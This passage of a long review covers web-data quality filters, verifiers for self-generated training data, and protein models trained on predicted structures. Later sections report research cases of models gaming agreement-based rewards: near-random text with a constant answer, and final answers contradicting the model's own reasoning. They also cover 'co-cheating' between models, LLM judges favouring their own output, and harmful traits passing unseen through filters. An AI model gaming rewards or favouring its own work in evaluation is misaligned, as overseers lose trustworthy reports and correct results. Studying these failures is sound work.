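DCLM's main score averages 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers. The fastText filter raised the score of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 27.5 to 30.2. The choice of positive examples for the filter mattered even more. A model with about 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 with DCLM's chosen examples, 37.5 with a mixture like the one used for GPT-3, and 35.7 with Wikipedia. Loosening the filter's threshold to keep 15% of documents lowered the score to 39.8, and keeping 20% lowered it to 38.7.

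The two filters favour different abilities. In *SmolLM2* (2025), models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on MMLU and ARC, while those trained on DCLM scored higher on two tests of common sense. Both filters also depend on model output, even when people wrote every page they select. FineWeb-Edu's filter imitates Llama's ratings, and DCLM's selects text that resembles a set of examples partly generated by models.

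### Errors of exclusion

Penedo and colleagues' classifier reproduced Llama's ratings on the 50,000 test pages with an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines precision, the share of pages the classifier kept that Llama would also have kept, and recall, the share of pages Llama would have kept that the classifier also kept. If both were 82% and errors were equally common on long and short pages, FineWeb-Edu would contain about 230 billion tokens that Llama would have rejected and lack about as many that Llama would have kept.

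Anyone can find pages the classifier wrongly included by reading a sample of FineWeb-Edu, just as a biochemist can find a wrong EC number by testing the protein. To find pages it wrongly rejected, someone would have to go back to FineWeb and read what the classifier left out. That is possible because FineWeb is public, but Penedo and colleagues note that developers often treat their curation choices as trade secrets.

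The F1 score also measures only agreement with Llama's ratings, which may themselves be wrong. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), three people rated each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1, a later version of the model that rated pages for FineWeb-Edu. The raters were master's students, and the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most when a model reworded them, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller. But the cutoff is 3, so an error of that size in Llama's ratings would move many pages across it, and the classifier would learn the same error.

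### A preference for a style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also tested whether the classifier responds to style. They took 100,000 FineWeb pages and had a language model rewrite each one like a Wikipedia article, with instructions to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on which of three classifiers they used, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to at least 3. (The paper's abstract gives about 7% for the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and its main text gives 6%.)

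That is a large effect for a filter that keeps only about 9% of the text. Some of the changes may be legitimate, because rewriting can make a muddled page clearer. The researchers also warn that the rewriting introduced errors. Still, the average score rose in all 26 subject areas they checked.

This preference could give generated text an advantage, since language models often write in a tidy, explanatory style. *It's All Training* (2026) used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to score 100 English documents from each of several collections. SYNTH, a fully synthetic training set, averaged 2.23, compared with 1.64 for a Wikipedia collection and 1.21 for FineWeb. The paper presents this as evidence of SYNTH's quality, which it may be, but a classifier that rewards style would produce the same ranking.

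A filter that passes model-written pages at even a modestly higher rate than human-written ones would change the makeup of the dataset. Suppose models wrote 10% of the pages in a crawl, and the filter passes 20% of those pages but only 8% of the human-written ones. Model-written pages would then make up 22% of the filtered dataset. In the theory of model collapse, errors fade faster when a larger share of each new batch is human data, so a filter like this would slow the recovery.

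### Dialects, topics and languages

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined the kind of filter used for GPT-3 and argued that choosing "high-quality" examples always involves a value judgement. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for the effects of such choices on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. They searched public training sets with a dialect classifier, which identified the variety in about one in 3,300 FineWeb documents but only one in 110,000 FineWeb-Edu documents.

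They also ran 16 automated filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English, the variety common on sites like Wikipedia. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

However, the dialect classifier is unreliable on web pages because its developers trained it on tweets. Human readers found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts from another web dataset that it scored highest for the dialect. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a good filter should remove. The thirtyfold difference between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu may therefore be a poor estimate of how much real dialect the filter removed.

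Separately, Penedo and colleagues found that their FineWeb model was generally better than their FineWeb-Edu model at predicting a collection of African American tweets. It was also better at predicting posts from 4chan and Gab, two sites notorious for hateful content. Filtering by a single score for educational value can't remove the abuse and keep the dialect, because both are informal writing that teaches no school subject.

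The filter also changes the mix of topics. Penedo and colleagues grouped samples from both datasets by subject and found that FineWeb-Edu had relatively more text about education, history and politics, and less about business, law, entertainment and travel. DCLM's filter may have a different bias. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports training a fastText classifier on the same kinds of examples as DCLM's and examining its odd decisions. The paper suggests that the classifier learned to treat news articles as low quality because the positive examples were mostly questions and answers.

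Both projects exclude other languages outright, and Mohri and colleagues found that the English-only rule alone removes 72% of the tokens in DCLM's pool. Developers working in other languages have to build their own filters. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) tried the FineWeb-Edu classifier, found that it worked poorly on Portuguese, and trained a new one on scores from GPT-4o. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) trained a German classifier on 500,000 pages scored by a newer Llama model. Both used the English FineWeb-Edu prompt or a translation of it, so an American project's criteria for educational text now help select Portuguese and German pages too.

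### What the score measures

Developers often assume that a filter finds web pages resembling their good examples. Apple researchers Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, originally titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*. They trained classifiers to distinguish several reference sets from ordinary web text, then trained language models on the highest-scoring 20% of the web, the highest-scoring 1%, and other fractions.

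With most reference sets, stricter filtering generally gave better results on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test. But as filtering became stricter, the models' error in predicting the reference set itself usually fell at first and then rose. For two of the reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

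The explanation lies in what the classifier calculates. If a kind of page makes up a share h of the reference set and a share w of the web, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives it the score

h/(h + w)

Suppose tutorials make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web, while exam questions make up 1% of the reference set and 0.05% of the web. Tutorials score 10/(10 + 5), or 0.67, and exam questions score 1/(1 + 0.05), or 0.95. A strict filter keeps the exam questions and rejects the tutorials, even though the reference set has ten times as many tutorials. The filter therefore favors text that is rare on the web as well as text that resembles the reference set.

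Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by sorting one reference set into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The top tenth was the most similar to ARC-Easy, which explains how the benchmark result could improve while prediction of the whole set got worse. The filter can therefore be relied on to keep a kind of text only if that text is much more common in the reference set than on the web.

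The researchers think this selection is useful because reference documents that look like ordinary web text are often the worse ones. They conclude that filters work mainly by removing bad text, and that the score measures a page's fit to common benchmarks more than its general quality.

If so, benchmark gains are weak evidence that a filter doesn't exclude too much. Some of the gains may also come from leaked test questions. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed benchmark questions into a large web collection and found that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers tended to rank them highly, so filtering may increase the share of leaked questions in the training data. Leaks don't seem to explain DCLM's results, though. When Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with MMLU and another benchmark, their model's accuracy did not fall on either.

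### What the rejected text is worth

Mohri and colleagues measured the harm from rejecting text more directly. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it, with filters ranging from a single simple rule to the full DCLM pipeline. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the data as many times as seemed useful.

With little computation, training on the unfiltered text gave the worst results. With more computation, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted each of three other text collections, including FineWeb-Edu, better after training on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. The rejected pages had therefore helped the models predict even the sort of text that quality filters favour.

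Part of the advantage came from having more text. The DCLM pipeline left 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so training on that version repeated the same text many times. A developer with trillions of filtered tokens needs far less repetition. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of DCLM's 240-trillion-token pool could start to beat the rule-filtered version at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is roughly nine million times the computation used for DCLM's own 7-billion-parameter model, so filtering still makes sense for most developers.

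These results concern average prediction error, so they don't show which rejected pages were useful or how filtering affects rare dialects and subjects.

### Filters trained on filtered data

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Madappally Jose and colleagues (2023) used CLIP models, which score how well a caption matches a picture, to choose training pairs for new CLIP models. A model's accuracy at recognising objects did not predict how useful it was as a filter. One model that performed 30% worse than OpenAI's CLIP models on a standard recognition test filtered just as well. Fang and colleagues concluded that the hope that better models would make better filters, so that a developer could improve both in turn, "does not seem to be true".

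The quality of the filter's training data mattered much more. Filter models were first trained on 10 million well-matched pairs, which were then gradually replaced with unfiltered pairs from the web. The models' own accuracy declined steadily, but their usefulness as filters dropped as soon as even a small share of the pairs were unfiltered. After that, the data they selected was only slightly better than unfiltered data. A likely reason is that a model trained on mismatched captions learns to accept them. An ordinary accuracy test would have shown only a mild decline and missed most of the loss in filtering quality.

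Newer results are more encouraging, within limits. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, trained a CLIP model on 11.5 million unfiltered image-text pairs and used it to select the best-matching 30%. They trained a new model from scratch on that selection, used it to select from the full collection again, and continued for four rounds. The scores below are averages over 38 tasks.

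| Model | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Everything | 13.5 |
| Round 2 | 30% selected by round 1 | 14.6 |
| Round 3 | 30% selected by round 2 | 15.4 |
| Round 4 | 30% selected by round 3 | 15.6 |
| One run, four times as long | Everything | 18.4 |

The gains shrank from 1.1 points to 0.2, which is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A single model trained on everything for as long as the four rounds combined did much better. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that, within one training run, better versions of a model also made better filters. They don't think their results contradict those of Fang and colleagues, who compared models trained separately on different data.

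The experiments also gave a reason to keep some unfiltered data. In longer runs, training only on pairs chosen by OpenAI's CLIP gave a score of 17.3, compared with 19.0 for all the data and 19.6 for a mixture of the two, though the last two scores are too close to separate reliably. CLIP performs poorly on things that appeared after its training, such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle, so a filter based on it may reject good pictures of them. Adding unfiltered data can help later models learn what the filter didn't recognise.

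Developers of language models already filter the output of other filters and train new filters on it. *IMU-1* (2026) trains on DCLM-edu, which is DCLM's selected pages filtered again with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and uses the same classifier to select synthetic textbooks. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tried using the highest-scoring part of its own dataset as the positive examples for a new classifier. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) repeatedly retrains a classifier on documents that earlier versions selected from FineWeb-Edu.

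Applying filters in sequence compounds their errors. If two filters each wrongly reject 18% of good pages, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 33% of good pages. If both are biased against the same kinds of page, they reject fewer good pages in total, but the losses are concentrated in those kinds.

Nait Saada and colleagues tested a filter built on filtered text. They used a set of instructions and answers to select the top 20% of a web collection, then used that selection as the reference set for a second filter and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the final selection scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the first. This shows that a second filter can help, but the final selection was also much stricter. Comparing it with the top 1% from the first filter would show how much the second filter contributed.

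Hardly anyone has measured what happens to web text when each new language model helps filter the training data for the next over several rounds. Young (2025), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes this repeated filtering to remove harmful content, and says that existing work filters the data only once. Young notes that Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter training data for Llama 3, but says that nobody has systematically studied repeating the process.

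Young's paper contains proofs but no experiments. In the proposed procedure, each model can only remove documents from what the previous one left, so the process must eventually stop at a collection that the model trained on it would remove nothing from. Young acknowledges that such a collection isn't necessarily good, and that models might become worse at recognising harmful text as they see less of it.

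Wrong rejections would also accumulate under this procedure. If each round removes 5% of the remaining good documents, only 60% are left after ten rounds, the same decline as when a label is copied ten times with a 5% error rate. Nicolicioiu and colleagues avoided this by selecting from the full collection in every round, so that a later model could recover documents an earlier one had rejected. This works only if the developer has kept the rejected documents.

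## Models that check their own generated training data

Developers can filter data from their own models, as they do with web pages that other people have published. A model generates more examples than the developer needs, such as answers to maths problems. A verifier, which may be a program, a person or another model, accepts or rejects each one. The developer then trains a model on only the accepted examples and can use that model to generate the next round.

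Repeated rounds of training on a model's own output tend to end in model collapse if the data isn't checked. Checking it leads to results that range from steady improvement to a model that gives the same answer to every question. The outcome depends largely on whether the verifier has information that the generating model lacks.

### How accurate the verifier has to be

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, a linear algebra problem whose answers a computer can check. The model's usual answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of them. But choosing the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability brought accuracy back to 19.2%, so the model's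 own probabilities did not help to identify the good answers.

Their theory covers questions with two possible answers. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct label, and ψ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. After the check, correct labels make up (1 − p)φ of the original data and wrong ones make up pψ. The correct labels outnumber the wrong ones when

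p < φ/(φ + ψ)

Feng and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the accepted labels reaches 100% accuracy if p is below this threshold and 0% if p is above it.

A verifier that accepts 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones has an error threshold of 75%, so training succeeds even if the generator is wrong 60% of the time. If the verifier accepts 70% of wrong labels instead, the threshold drops to 56% and training with the same generator fails. Strictness alone doesn't help. A verifier that rejects 90% of both correct and wrong labels has a threshold of 50%, the same as no verifier.

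The change was more gradual in the eigenvalue experiment. A new model trained on 10 million unverified answers, 50 times as many examples as the generator had learned from, was worse than the generator. A perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The new model matched the generator at a threshold of about 65%, which corresponds to accepting every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. The theorem would require a better verifier for a generator that is wrong 80% of the time, but matching the generator is much easier than reaching perfect accuracy.

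A stronger model isn't necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Meta's Llama-2 write news summaries, then compared ways of choosing which summaries to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on its selections worked about as well as training on random ones. Training on Llama-2's own selections produced a model better than the original. Feng and colleagues think this is because Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn from. The new model also benefited from news articles that the generator hadn't trained on, so the improvement didn't come from Llama-2's output alone.

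Comparing each generated summary with one written by a professional produced the best selections. Training on the top eighth of the generated summaries beat training on all the human summaries. But the comparison requires human summaries, which limits how much human work the method saves.

### A reliable check with unreliable help

A filter can't add correct answers for problems the model never solves, so Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) added an outside source of answers in *Escaping Collapse*. That source may be wrong most of the time.

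In each round of the procedure, the model attempts every problem several times, and a check keeps the correct answers. An outside source answers the problems that the model failed, and those answers go into the training data unchecked. If one of these outside answers is right, the next model will sometimes reproduce it, and the check will then accept it.

Let β be the smallest share of problems that the outside source answers correctly in any round, and ε the error rate that the developer is willing to tolerate. If the unchecked answers have a total weight of ε in each round's training data, the number of rounds needed is at most about

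(ln(2/ε) + 2)/β + 1

Reaching 95% accuracy takes 58 rounds if the source is right 10% of the time, and 570 if it is right 1% of the time. A less accurate source slows the process but doesn't stop it, provided that the check never makes a mistake and the model can fit its training data perfectly.

Amin and colleagues tested the procedure with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

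| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 21.9% |
| Five rounds, no check | 15.3% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% |
| Five rounds, correct answers only | 37.1% |
| Five rounds, correct answers plus outside help | 44.6% |

The "outside" answers came from the original Gemma model, and the researchers used the answer key to pick correct ones where the model had produced any. When they made half of the outside answers wrong, accuracy was still 43.8%. On a set of programming tasks with only 374 training problems, the extra answers made little difference to performance on new tasks.

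### Converging on the verifier

Most verifiers make mistakes, and their mistakes can follow a pattern. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that has its own estimate of the truth and accepts any example close enough to it. The paper uses linear regression, so the estimate is a set of coefficients.

In a single round, the check removes some of the random error in the generated data but pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. Training on the checked data helps if the first effect is larger. Over many rounds, with enough generated data, the model ends up at the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

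Early gains can reverse. Suppose a model is estimating a number whose true value is 10. The model starts at 8, and the verifier's estimate is 10.5. If each round halves the distance between the model and the verifier, the model's estimate moves to 9.25, 9.88, 10.19 and 10.34. Its error falls from 2 to about 0.1 after two rounds, then rises towards 0.5. That is still a quarter of the original error, but stopping after two rounds would have given a more accurate model. In Yi and colleagues' theory, a stricter verifier moves the model to the same endpoint faster.

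Their image experiment started with a generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. The verifier was trained on up to 60,000 real digits and kept the 10% of generated digits that looked most realistic. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 digits scored 17.6. Verification passed on much of what the verifier had learned from real images. Verifiers trained on fewer images gave smaller gains, and with the weakest ones the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

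### Checks that are too strict or too narrow

Even a verifier with access to the true values can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses a verifier that accepts a generated answer only if it falls within a set distance of the true value. When developers update only some of a model's parameters, a common way to save computation, tightening this limit first lowers the model's error and then raises it. A tight limit leaves fewer answers to train on, and these may come mostly from questions the model already answered accurately, so training on them improves it little.

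Adding some randomness to the model's answers can help. Suppose a model always answers 8 when the truth is 10. A strict verifier rejects every answer, and the model learns nothing. If the answers scatter widely around 8, some land near 10 and pass. Sheen and Zhou found that when developers update every parameter, the inherited part of the error scales with the fourth power of the ratio of the limit to the scatter. Halving the limit therefore cuts that part to roughly a sixteenth, provided the limit is already well below the scatter and enough answers still pass. Too much scatter raises the error again.

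A verifier can also check data against too narrow a sample. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that can't pool its patient records with other hospitals' and checks generated records against its own. The check favours records that resemble the hospital's patients and discards realistic records of other kinds of patient.

They modeled this with bell curves, keeping the generated values nearest to a local target. They also kept all the older data in the pool, which normally preserves most of the variance, but with the narrow check the variance still fell to zero.

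If the curve is already centred on the target and the check keeps the nearest half of the values, each new batch has 14% of the pool's variance. By the formula for errors in a growing database, about 100^(−0.86), or 2%, of the original variance remains once the pool has grown a hundredfold. Every accepted value meets the local standard, so the hospital would have no reason to suspect the check. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss by building a shared reference from several institutions' data without exchanging the raw records.

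### Majority votes as labels

Some systems have no outside verifier. They have a model answer the same question several times and treat the most common answer as correct.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds such a system from two copies of one language model. One copy, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The system keeps only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, to exclude those that are too easy or too hard. The Solver then trains by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, and receives a reward whenever its answer matches the pseudo-label. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers agree.

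Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the pseudo-labels with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The share that matched fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. A separate check with Google's Gemini gave lower figures and covered a fourth round. The table shows those figures for the 4-billion-parameter version and for a variant that used a single model for both roles. Before training, the model's average maths score was 42.57.

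| Round | Labels correct, two models | Maths score, two models | Labels correct, one model | Maths score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.06 | 63.4% | 47.31 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.44 | 46.6% | 46.95 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.12 | 32.6% | 45.57 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.52 | 33.8% | 43.89 |

Labels initially got worse because the questions got harder. On the first round's questions, the Solver's accuracy rose from 48% before training to 61% after three rounds. But the Solver from round one scored 59% on those questions and only 47% on the third round's. Similarly, software that copies protein labels is least reliable for proteins unlike any that biochemists have tested.

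GPT-4o and Gemini also make mistakes, probably more on harder questions, so their errors could explain some of the measured decline. A similar system described in *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives cleaner evidence because people verified the answers. Its label accuracy fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds, or to 72% when training also drew on a memory of past errors. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an estimated fall from 72% to 61% over three rounds for VisPlay, a system that works with images.

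Wrong labels may not be the main reason that scores eventually fall. Huang and colleagues' smallest model began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while their 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 49% correct. They suspect that the decline comes from a loss of diversity, as in model collapse. Rising scores are also weak evidence that the labels are right. They note that other researchers have tried to improve reasoning with random rewards, which contain no information about correctness.

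The decline isn't inevitable. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a system whose pseudo-labels became more accurate over three rounds. The system starts with easy problems that already have correct answers and moves gradually to harder, unlabelled ones. It selects from an existing set of problems, whereas R-Zero rewards the Challenger for finding questions the Solver is unsure about.

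### Agreement without correctness

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on majority votes for much longer. On two sets of problems, its best results were about as good as those from training on the true answers. On a third, harder set, it improved about as fast as the model trained on true answers for 400 to 600 steps, then got much worse while the other model kept improving.

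The reward rose sharply as accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. All its attempts agreed, so they all earned the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal under their rule, which rewards agreement whether or not the answer is correct.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on majority votes whose final answers contradicted its reasoning. Asked how much sugar to dissolve in water, the model calculated the correct mass, 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned full marks because every attempt at each problem had given 0 as the final answer.

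*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes makes the model's most likely answer to each question even more likely, whether or not it is right. This explains the early gains. Suppose a model gives the right answer to question A 60% of the time. On question B, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average accuracy is 45%. If training makes the model always give its most likely answer, it will get A right and B wrong every time, and its average will rise to 50%. But it will no longer produce the right answer to B, so later votes can't recover it.

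Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training. Other remedies try to preserve minority answers. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) compares ordinary majority-vote training with a method that maintains variety among the answers. The accuracy of the majority vote soon stopped rising under the ordinary method, but under the other it kept improving and levelled off higher. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes further methods, including one that requires agreement across related questions and one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote.

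### Checks with errors of their own

A proof checker tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. A unit test runs a program and compares its output with the expected result. Either can have faults, but those faults don't come from the model that wrote the proof or program. A wrong answer is no more likely to pass because the model is confident in it or produces it many times.

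*Tempo-Zero* (2026) describes a system that learns to answer questions about videos and gets the correct answers by running programs. Compared with these answers, a majority vote would have given the wrong label in 52.5% of 7,420 groups of attempts. The larger of the two models did better, but its votes were still wrong 48.2% of the time.

These checks cover only what someone has specified. A program can pass every unit test and fail on an input the tests don't include, and a valid proof may prove a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. Tests can also miss a model's errors if a model writes them. Huang and colleagues mention systems in which one model writes programs and another writes the tests. If both misread the task in the same way, the wrong program passes.

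*False Frontiers* (2026) calls a related problem "co-cheating". In the systems it studies, one model writes questions and answers from documents, and a second model trains on them. The second model's performance on new questions then determines the first model's reward. If the first model misreads a document, the second can learn the mistake and later repeat it, and the system counts their agreement as success. As training continued, this false agreement rose along with the reward.

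Asking the same model to verify each answer six more times, three of them without the document, removed only part of the false agreement. As another remedy, the paper trains two scoring models on separate sets of documents and has each score only questions from the other model's set, so that a model that learns a mistake from a document can't use it to approve questions from that same document. But both models could still share mistakes they had before this training.

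### Judges that prefer their own work

Essays, research plans and many other outputs have no answer key or unit test, so developers often ask a language model to judge them. These judges tend to favour their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often distinguish their own text from that of people and other models. When the researchers trained models to do this better, the models' preference for their own text also grew.

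Preferring one's own work is a fault only if the other work is at least as good. Epoch AI, a research group, tested recent models on tasks from its own work and reported that the models preferred their own output to better human work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

In Feng and colleagues' formula, self-preference raises ψ, the chance that the verifier accepts a bad example, when the example is the judge's own mistake. Self-preference can also shrink the human share of the data. If a judge accepts 60% of model-written answers and 40% of equally good human ones, a pool that starts half human ends up 40% human after one selection and 31% after two. The single-model version of R-Zero may have had a related weakness. Its labels were less accurate than the standard version's in every round, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that both sets and answers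 the questions becomes overconfident.

Using a different model as the judge means the generator no longer evaluates its own output. But the judge's errors still aren't independent of the generator's if the two models learned from much of the same text, and Llama-3's poor selections show that a capable model can be a poor verifier even when it is separate from the generator.

### Traits that pass through filters

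All of these methods assume that a good enough verifier could find something wrong with any bad example. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where this assumption fails.

Researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They filtered the data to remove any sign of the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way.

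The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student had started from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Giving the teacher a trait slightly changes its parameters, which affects everything it writes, including lists of numbers. If the student starts with the same parameters, learning to imitate any of the teacher's output shifts its parameters in the same direction. Imitation doesn't consistently move a student with different starting parameters towards the trait.

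When a developer retrains a model on its own filtered output, the generator and the new model usually share a base. The new model could therefore pick up a trait that none of the examples shows, even if the verifier is right about every example.

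## Protein models trained on predicted structures and functions

AlphaFold 2, the neural network that made protein structure prediction reliable in 2020, was trained mostly on structures predicted by an earlier version of the network, and it came close to experimental accuracy. Three years later, DeepECtransformer was trained to predict enzyme functions using database labels, about 99% of which came from automatically annotated records. More than half of the labels it gave to several hundred poorly understood *E. coli* proteins conflict with existing evidence.

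### AlphaFold 2's second round of training

When Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) described AlphaFold in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, experimenters had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins. The team added predicted structures to their training data through a procedure called self-distillation. They first trained a network on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), then used it to predict structures for about 350,000 varied sequences. They kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of experimental and predicted structures.

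According to *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*, a technical blog post about how structure models use synthetic data, the team selected 355,993 sequences, each with at least 200 known relatives. Throughout training, 75% of the examples were predicted structures for these sequences and 25% were experimental structures.

The filter worked on single amino acids. For each one, the network predicted a range of likely distances to others in the chain. The team compared this range with the typical distances between any two amino acids equally far apart along a chain, and left the amino acid out of the training score if the prediction was hardly more specific. Training could therefore use a protein's well-predicted core without its doubtful ends.

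The team made the second network's task harder because a network would gain little from copying answers it already gives. They trained it to reproduce the first network's predictions from cropped pieces of each protein and only a sample of the related sequences, which are a major source of evidence about structure. Verifiers help when they have information that the generator lacks, and here the predicted structures probably carried information from the sequences the second network wasn't given.

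Jumper and colleagues report that training on experimental structures alone gave high accuracy, and that self-distillation improved it considerably. According to the blog post, self-distillation was among the most effective components in the team's ablation study, which measured how accuracy changed when they removed parts of the system.

Several things limited the damage that wrong predictions could do. There was one main round of self-training, and a quarter of the examples remained experimental. The network's uncertainty was also informative. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, its confidence score rose almost one for one with actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76. (This is a different score from the one used in the filter.)

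The final check was CASP14, a blind competition in 2020 in which entrants predicted structures that experimenters had solved but not yet released. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. On 3,144 later PDB chains with no close match in the training set, its median error was 1.46 ångströms. Comparison with these experimental coordinates would probably have exposed any large systematic error introduced by self-training, whereas the cancer microbiome classifiers never had such an independent test.

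### Regions without a fixed shape

Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, so experiments yield no coordinates for them. Training on the PDB or testing against it therefore can't correct a model that gets these regions wrong.

This became a problem for AlphaFold 3, a diffusion model released in 2024. According to the blog post, it tended to fill disordered regions with compact structure that looked plausible but was wrong. The older AlphaFold-Multimer predicts long, loose ribbons for the same regions. AlphaFold 3's developers therefore ran the older model on roughly 14,000 to 25,000 PDB proteins with missing regions and added its predictions to the training data. The ribbons aren't the regions' real shapes either, but they don't suggest a false fold. The less capable model produced more useful training data for this purpose, much as Llama-2 chose more useful training summaries than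 Llama-3 did.

AlphaFold 3 learned to predict structures from both experimental and predicted examples, but it learned to estimate its own errors only from experimental ones. Measuring a prediction's error requires a true structure to compare it with. If AlphaFold 3 had learned to estimate errors from predicted structures, it could have reproduced the misplaced confidence of the model that generated them.

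### Models trained on other models' structures

Boltz-1, an open model released in 2024, trained partly on AlphaFold 2's predictions. Its successor, Boltz-2, draws 60% of its training examples from experimental data, 30% from AlphaFold 2's predictions and 10% from Boltz-1's. By the count used for protein labels, Boltz-1's predictions have a copy depth of about three, because AlphaFold 2 had also trained on predictions. But each model also trained on experimental structures, so none relied entirely on predictions.

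According to the blog post, 97% of the training data for OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, is synthetic. That figure matches the number of structures in each collection, so experimental structures may make up a larger share of the examples used in training if the developers sample them more often.

Developers disagree about whether to keep predicted structures in the training data until the end of training. Boltz-1 used only experimental data for its last 15,000 training steps. When SeedFold's developers removed its 26.5 million predicted structures partway through training, the model immediately became less accurate at predicting structure within proteins. They attribute the drop to its newer type of network, which has less geometry built in than AlphaFold 2 and has to learn more from examples.

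Models that design new proteins learn which sequences go with which shapes, so mismatched pairs teach them false associations. NVIDIA reports that the AlphaFold Database of predicted structures contains pairs that leading folding models, including AlphaFold 2, can't reproduce, and concludes that many of the sequences may not fold into their listed shapes. NVIDIA built a replacement dataset for its design model, Proteina-Atomistica. It used the program ProteinMPNN to propose new sequences for representative shapes from the database, then predicted the shapes of those sequences with a folding model to obtain matching pairs.

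This makes the training pairs consistent, but agreement between two models doesn't prove that a protein folds as predicted. The method also probably favours shapes that folding models predict easily, which would give the design model fewer examples of natural proteins that are hard to predict.

### An enzyme model trained on database labels

In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained DeepECtransformer on 22.5 million enzymes with complete EC numbers from the April 2018 release of UniProtKB. Only about 1% of them could have come from Swiss-Prot, and the rest came from TrEMBL. Kim and colleagues had no filter for doubtful labels comparable to the one AlphaFold 2's developers had used to exclude uncertain predictions.

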